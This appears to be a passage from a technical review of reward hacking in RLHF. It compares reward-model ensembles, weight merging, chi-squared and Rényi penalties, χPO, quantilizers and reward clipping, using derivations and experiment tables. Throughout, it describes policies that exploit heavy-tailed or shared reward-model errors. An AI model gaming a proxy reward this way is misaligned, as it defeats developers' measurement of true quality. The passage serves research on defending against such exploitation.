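The form of the reward may help explain why such a small fraction mattered. If an evaluator that has the answer gives "Yes" a probability of one in a million, the reward is −13.8, while solutions that an evaluator wrongly accepts elsewhere score close to zero. The algorithm did not rescale rewards to the same spread on every problem, so these rejections could have strongly influenced training. However, the result comes from one small model on problems with definite answers.

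Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles in response selection instead of training. They sampled up to 32 responses per prompt from two small language models and scored them with reward models from three families. An ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent members. But they measured error against another learned reward model. Noise in that model looks like error shared by the ensemble members, so the true figure may be higher.

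Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the selected response's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for the other. The gap in quality between the selected response and the best available one fell by only 10% and 16%, respectively. The earlier calculation for correlated members predicts this pattern. But each panel contained particular reward models, so some of the difference may come from the quality of the individual members rather than their number.

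A second audit avoided that problem by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models. It used mathematics problems with known answers, so it didn't need another reward model to judge quality. On average, all five together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one alone, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

The audit had only 120 test problems and a weak 360-million-parameter model that solved about 3% of problems per attempt. The results for the full ensemble, given 32 attempts at each problem, come down to a handful of answers:

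| Way of choosing | Correct answers selected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, a method that models shared influences on the scores | 11 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum, uncertainty penalty or covariance weighting | 13 each |

About 44 of the 120 problems had at least one correct attempt, so every method missed most of the correct answers. No method clearly beat the mean, but a difference of one or two answers doesn't rule out a useful advantage.

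### How strongly errors correlate

Kohli's nine judges made correlated errors, so together they were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the main set of 1,000 questions, which asked whether one sentence follows from another. It would have been right on about 94% if the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently. Kohli's estimate allows for some questions being harder than others, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the main analysis.

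All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer.

| Question set | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (three possible answers) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (three possible answers) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (two possible answers) | 88.7% | 91.2% |

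The best single judge matched or beat the panel each time. This comparison somewhat favors single judges, because Kohli identified the best one from the same results. Qwen3-32B came first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a developer might not have known which to choose. Still, weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating their error patterns recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when the method could use the correct answers.

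The panel was also equivalent to only about 2.0 independent judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses. This task is closer to what a reward model does, so the problem isn't limited to questions about sentences.

On MNLI, the correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, depending on the pair. The least correlated pair was equivalent to 1.72 independent judges and the most correlated pair to 1.25, while five judges were equivalent to 1.96 on average. Two accurate judges with weakly correlated errors could therefore provide most of the independence of a typical panel of five.

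The overlap extends well beyond these nine models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 350 models and, in Kohli's summary, found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, since two random mistakes on a four-option question would match a third of the time. Many of the models are also fine-tuned versions of the same base models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, and probably inherited the same mistakes.

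Shared errors also make disagreement less useful for choosing which new comparisons to label. In 2022, Gleave and Irving chose examples on which an ensemble of language reward models was uncertain, and did no better than with random examples. Afrin and Shihab tried a related method for choosing DPO training data, but three training runs were too few to show whether it helped.

### Merging reward models into one

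Running five reward models on every output takes a lot of compute. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several fine-tuned models into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Ramé and colleagues introduced a version for reward models, called WARM, in 2024. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work averaged only models that shared pretraining. Networks with separate pretraining generally store the same information in different places, so averaging their parameters would not produce a working model.

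Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, build the variety of an ensemble into one network. They make eight copies of certain layers in a language model. One copy processes every token, and a router chooses among the other seven, so that the copies can specialize as the network learns from human preferences. They then merge all eight back into ordinary layers using a weighted average.

The comparison covered the merged models, WARM, and four-member ensembles that used the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. All of these started from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. During PPO with a small KL penalty, the merged models that had used four or six routed copies per token generally had the highest gold scores. Their scores still fell after peaking but stayed well above those from a single reward model.

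The reward models in this comparison were weak. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, the single model picked the preferred response only 44.6% of the time, worse than chance. The ensembles reached about 55%, and the best merged model 57.6%. The gold model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so it could have missed errors they shared.

Merging sometimes lost part of the benefit. With six routed copies per token, the gold score generally kept rising throughout PPO for the unmerged network, but for the merged network it reached a higher peak and then declined. The result also depended on the weight of the always-active copy. At a weight of 0.1, the proxy reward rose substantially late in training while the gold score fell.

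### Which kinds of diversity have helped

Varying the random seed in fine-tuning helps most when individual errors are large, as in the noisy simulation, and it brought modest gains on human preferences. Using separately pretrained members did better across the model sizes and on both preference tasks that Eisenstein and colleagues tabulated. This advantage is the best supported because they compared the two methods directly. Each member requires its own pretraining run, which would be very expensive for a large model. The team released its 15 pretrained T5 models so that others could study such ensembles without pretraining their own.

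The benefit of using different model families in an ensemble is less clear. The four evaluators in the mathematics experiment came from four families and still accepted the same bad reasoning, but the experiment did not compare them with four evaluators from one family. Afrin and Shihab withdrew an earlier finding about model families because both of their two-member ensembles turned out to come from the same family.

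Fewer experiments have tested reward models trained on different preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset, optimized a policy against one and scored it with the other. Both scores improved, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The two reward models had the same pretraining data, so the gap may have understated the error.

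Adding correct answers for 1% of the mathematics problems produced the largest improvement, more than adding three evaluators did. Summaries and advice have no answer key, so careful human ratings would have to take its place. None of these experiments tested how many ratings that would require, or whether the raters would notice an exploit that the reward models had learned to favor.

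## Penalties and reward limits that replace KL

Combining reward models leaves heavy tails in place and can't cancel an error that every member makes. Other proposals keep a single reward model and change the objective. Some replace KL divergence with a distance that grows much faster when a rare output becomes common. Others limit how much an output's probability can rise or how high its reward can be. These changes can stop a few extreme errors from making the proxy reward arbitrarily large, but they do little about errors on ordinary outputs, and they restrict rare good outputs as much as rare bad ones.

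### Why chi-squared divergence resists heavy tails

Let w be the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of w, so even a billionfold increase adds only about 21 to the average. Chi-squared divergence uses the square:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E[(w − 1)²], with the expectation over the reference policy's outputs

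The new policy's mean error is E[w · X], so the change in mean error is E[(w − 1)(X − E[X])]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

change in E[X] ≤ √(χ² · var(X))

This requires only that the error has finite variance, as it does in many heavy-tailed distributions. In the earlier Pareto example with a threshold of 10,000, the policy that raises the mean by 15 points has a KL divergence of only 0.020 nats. Its chi-squared divergence is about 1,000,000, because it makes its extreme outputs a billion times as common. Raising the threshold while keeping the same rise in the mean lowers the KL divergence but increases the chi-squared divergence. Any policy that achieves this rise must have a chi-squared divergence of at least 300.

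Suppose that training maximizes E[U] − (β/2) · χ². The best policy is then

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max(U(x, y) − λ, 0)/β

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The reward enters linearly instead of exponentially, and outputs below the cutoff disappear. The penalized objective can't exceed the reference policy's average reward by more than var(U)/(2β), so it has a maximum at every β.

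With a strong penalty, few outputs fall below the cutoff, and true utility rises by approximately cov(V, U)/β. If error and quality are uncorrelated, this gain is var(V)/β, the same as in the Gaussian calculation for KL. With a weak penalty, heavy-tailed error still dominates. The following table comes from numerical integration for a standard Gaussian V and independent Pareto error with tail x^(−3).

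| β | Cutoff λ | χ² | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.16 | 2.5 | 19 | 4.2 | 1.10 |
| 0.023 | 5 | 390 | 12.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.0052 | 10 | 3,800 | 28.1 | 0.21 |

Under a KL penalty, this example has no best policy at any β. The chi-squared penalty gives the developer a workable range of β, but true utility still rises to a peak and then falls within that range.

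A chi-squared penalty gives no protection if the variance of the reward error is infinite. With a tail of x^(−1.5), a policy can raise the mean error by 30 points at a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, or of 0.01 if it uses more extreme outputs.

### A guarantee on true utility, and state occupancy

Chi-squared divergence also fits the definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from the correlation r between proxy reward and true utility under the reference policy. Measure both in standard deviations. The proxy then equals r times the true utility plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with it and has variance 1 − r². Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz bound to the remainder gives

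rise in V ≥ (rise in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²))/r

If the correlation r between the proxy and true utility is 0.8, true utility must improve whenever the proxy gains more than 0.6 · √χ². This holds however the error depends on quality, as long as the correlation remains 0.8. But the developer has to measure true utility to know r, and the guarantee eventually stops applying as the penalty loosens, because the proxy gains less and less per unit of √χ².

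For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to state occupancy (how often the agent is in each state), whereas the usual KL penalty compares action probabilities within each state. For example, an agent might take a side road at its first step 50% of the time, when the reference policy does so 1% of the time, and then act exactly like the reference policy for 999 more steps. The KL divergence of its actions, averaged over the steps, is only 0.0016 nats, but the agent spends half its time in places the reference policy rarely visits, a difference that a penalty on state occupancy captures.

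Kwa and colleagues note that KL has the same weakness when applied to state occupancy, so the choice of divergence still matters. When a chatbot answers one prompt, the whole response is effectively a single action, so the distinction between actions and states disappears.

### Rényi penalties

Rényi divergence has an adjustable order α, greater than 1, which sets how heavily large ratios count:

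D_α(π ‖ π₀) = log E[w^α] / (α − 1), with the expectation over the reference policy's outputs

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. It equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α goes to infinity.

Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy for a fixed limit on this divergence. If the limit is generous enough, the policy produces only the top-scoring outputs. If those have a combined probability of one in a million under the reference policy, this takes 13.8 nats. Otherwise the best policy uses the whole limit, and its ratio is

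w ∝ max(U − λ, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

At α = 2, an output 100 points above the cutoff gets 100 times the weight of one that is 1 point above it. At α = 3, it gets 10 times the weight, and under a KL penalty with β = 1, it gets e^99 times the weight. The slow growth of the weights above the cutoff limits the weight of extremely high-scoring outputs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this protection to the truncation, but truncation removes only low-scoring outputs.

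Their main theorem for RLHF assumes that the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/C)^θ), up to a constant factor, for some scale C and some positive θ. This allows heavy tails when θ is below 1. Under that assumption,

rise in expected proxy reward ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where c depends on α and θ. The theorem has two important limits:

- It bounds the proxy reward. True utility could still fall while the proxy reward stays within the bound.
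- It doesn't cover power laws such as the Pareto distribution, or even the lognormal, because their tails fall too slowly for any θ.

The bound is also loose. With θ = 0.5 and α = 2, its constants allow a rise of about 335 times C even when the two policies are identical and there is no rise. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is zero in that case.

Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy-Schwarz, extends the protection to power laws if the order α is high enough. For a tail of x^(−a), α must exceed a/(a − 1), which is 1.5 when a = 3 and 3 when a = 1.5. Developers can't be sure they have chosen a high enough order unless they can measure the tail.

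For best-of-n sampling, Zhang and colleagues show that

D_α(best-of-n ‖ π₀) ≤ log[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) ≤ log n

At α = 2, this limits the chi-squared divergence to at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Selecting the best of 64 outputs can therefore raise the mean error by at most 5.6 standard deviations, for any error distribution with finite variance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. True utility can still rise and then fall as n grows, as it did in the simulations by Kwa and colleagues.

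### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. They used a half-billion-parameter reward model for the proxy reward and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter one as the gold model. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept the score's original sign. At a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, 2 becomes 256 and 3 becomes 6,561.

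With the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and leveled off. In a separate test that used training to search for ways to exploit a reward model, an independent score eventually fell with the KL penalty but leveled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

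The comparison doesn't match the strength of the penalties. Every main run used β = 1, but Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so a higher order penalizes the same policy at least as heavily. A larger KL coefficient might also have prevented the collapse. In further runs, Zhang and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the reward and again saw stable gold rewards with Rényi penalties, but they list no KL run.

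Raising scores to a power creates the artificial tail but preserves the scores' order, so best-of-n sampling would choose the same responses before and after the change. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training overreacts to a few huge rewards, but the transformation adds no new mistakes about which response is better.

### Chi-squared penalties with bounded rewards

A KL penalty can also give too much weight to rare outputs even when no reward is extreme. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) covers rewards between 0 and a maximum R. A KL penalty lets an output's probability grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β), and adding a chi-squared term reduces that limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million with KL alone and about 21 with the added term.

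A version of their example shows the benefit and the drawback. Half the time, the reference policy gives a safe answer worth 0.5, and nearly all its other answers are worthless. Once in 2,000 attempts, it gives an unusual answer that hardly ever appears in the training comparisons, and the reward model scores this answer at 1.

| Policy, β = 0.05 | Frequency of the unusual answer | True utility if that answer is worthless | True utility if it is worth 1 |
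|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KL penalty | 95.7% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The chi-squared policy mostly gives the safe answer, for which the reward model had plenty of data. This avoids the disaster if the unusual answer is bad, but gives up nearly half the possible utility if that answer is good.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues apply this idea without a separate reward model by modifying DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces DPO's log w for each response with w + log w, which corresponds to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. They prove that, with enough comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays close to the reference policy in chi-squared divergence. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the language model is flexible enough to represent the best policy.

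They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarization data, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference is within the noise of three training runs. χPO's advantage appears when training goes on too long or the penalty is very weak. As in the Rényi experiment, an equal β doesn't mean an equally strong penalty, because χPO adds a second term to DPO's. The results therefore suggest that χPO tolerates poor settings better than DPO, but not that it beats well-tuned DPO.

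### Chi-squared sampling without training

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies the same penalty when choosing among sampled responses. Let ε be the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's own outputs. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the average size of the reward error on its outputs is at most √n · ε. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, this bound is 1, which is useless for rewards between 0 and 1. In the worst case, the loss does grow at about this rate. A developer who raises n to find good responses therefore also raises the error they risk.

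InferenceTimePessimism controls the strength of optimization separately from the number of samples. It draws a set of responses and uses their scores to estimate the cutoff λ. It then draws new responses, accepts each with a probability proportional to max(U − λ, 0)/β, and returns the first one accepted. Drawing more samples brings the result closer to the best chi-squared policy for the chosen β, instead of increasing optimization.

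On a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new method's accuracy did not decline. The theory guarantees only that performance stays above a fixed floor, so a policy that starts well above the floor could still get worse. The best β also depends on ε and on how far good policies are from the reference policy, and the developer normally knows neither.

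### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits the probability ratio directly. *Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) introduced the method, which ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, a developer could draw 1,000 responses, keep the 10 with the highest scores and pick one at random.

No output becomes more than 1/q times as common, so for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of,

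expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm under the reference policy)/q

The same inequality limits the average size of the reward error. It requires only a finite mean, so it covers power laws for which a chi-squared penalty fails. As the order of a Rényi penalty goes to infinity, its weights above the cutoff become equal, and the best policy becomes a quantilizer.

The harm bound is useful only if the reference policy's expected harm is low. For the earlier agent that deletes a company's records once in a million attempts, the expected harm is 1 point per attempt, so at q = 0.01 the bound is 100 points.

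The cutoff theorems of Kwa and colleagues show that when error is heavy-tailed and independent, true utility returns to the reference level as q shrinks, so q must not be too small. In the Gaussian and Pareto example, keeping the top 9.5% of outputs raises true utility by 1.28, slightly more than the best chi-squared result of 1.10. A perfect reward model would increase the gain only to 1.78, because the quantilizer treats all outputs above the cutoff alike. An excellent answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts would still appear only about once in 95,000.

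### Clipped and squashed rewards

A simpler option is to cap the reward, replacing every score above a maximum with that maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that this rules out catastrophic Goodhart because the reward then has no upper tail.

The cap also has to be low relative to β, according to the earlier condition for exploitation. With a cap 2 points above the ordinary score and β = 0.1, exploitation is still possible when exploits are as rare as one in 485 million outputs. With β = 0.5, an exploit must already appear in about 2% of outputs for exploitation to be possible.

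As the KL weight β goes to zero, the best policy under a clipped reward samples only outputs that reach the cap, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy. This is a quantilizer whose q is the fraction of reference outputs that reach the cap. Clipping therefore has the same drawback as quantilizing, because improving an output beyond the cap doesn't increase its reward.

The limit must apply to each output's score, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues consider a training objective that applies a bounded function to the expected reward, then subtracts the KL divergence. A policy that very rarely earns enormous rewards can bring the bounded term close to its maximum with almost no divergence. All near-optimal policies then have true utility close to that of the reference policy.

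Squashing can also preserve the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of a Pareto reward with tail x^(−3) gives a light, exponential tail, and the KL-penalized objective then has a best policy only when β is above 1/3. Any such transformation changes the training objective. The average of the logarithm, for example, gives much less weight to rare large successes. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores.

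Kwa and colleagues' objection about the trading agent applies to both clipping and squashing. When the true goal is heavy-tailed, limiting the reward can itself create reward error. If a trade is worth 1,000 and clipping reduces its reward to 1, the error is −999. Kwa and colleagues are less concerned when the reward was never the real goal, as in Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

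### Errors on ordinary outputs

All these methods treat rarity as a warning sign, so they do little about an error that affects many ordinary outputs. In the earlier list example, the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, and every ensemble member overrates them by 0.12 points. In a separate hypothetical case, one answer in 10,000 is 1 point better than the rest, and the reward model scores it correctly.

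| Method | Lists, originally 8% | Excellent answer, originally 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 49% | over 99.9% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.05, with a cap 0.5 points above the ordinary score | 49% | 69% |
| Chi-squared penalty, β = 0.05 | 26% | 0.2% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80% | 0.1% |

The cap has no effect on lists because their bonus is well below it. The quantilizer lets lists become ten times as common, which is almost enough to make every answer a list. The chi-squared penalty produces fewer lists, but it would suppress a real improvement of 0.12 points just as much. A KL penalty with β = 0.087 also produces lists 26% of the time and still produces the excellent answer 91% of the time. The chi-squared penalty therefore has no advantage against this kind of error, and it almost eliminates the benefit of the excellent answer.

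Huang, Block and colleagues prove that no selection method can avoid the problem altogether. In the worst case, a method that sees only the outputs, their probabilities under the reference policy and their proxy rewards falls short of some policy with chi-squared divergence at most C − 1 by at least

√(C · ε²)/4

where C is 16 or more and ε is again the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's own outputs. With C = 16 and ε = 0.2, the shortfall is 0.2 points, however much computing power the method uses. Their chi-squared sampler matches this limit up to a constant factor when its β is well chosen. Reducing the loss any further requires a smaller ε, which means a more accurate reward model on the outputs that the reference policy already produces.
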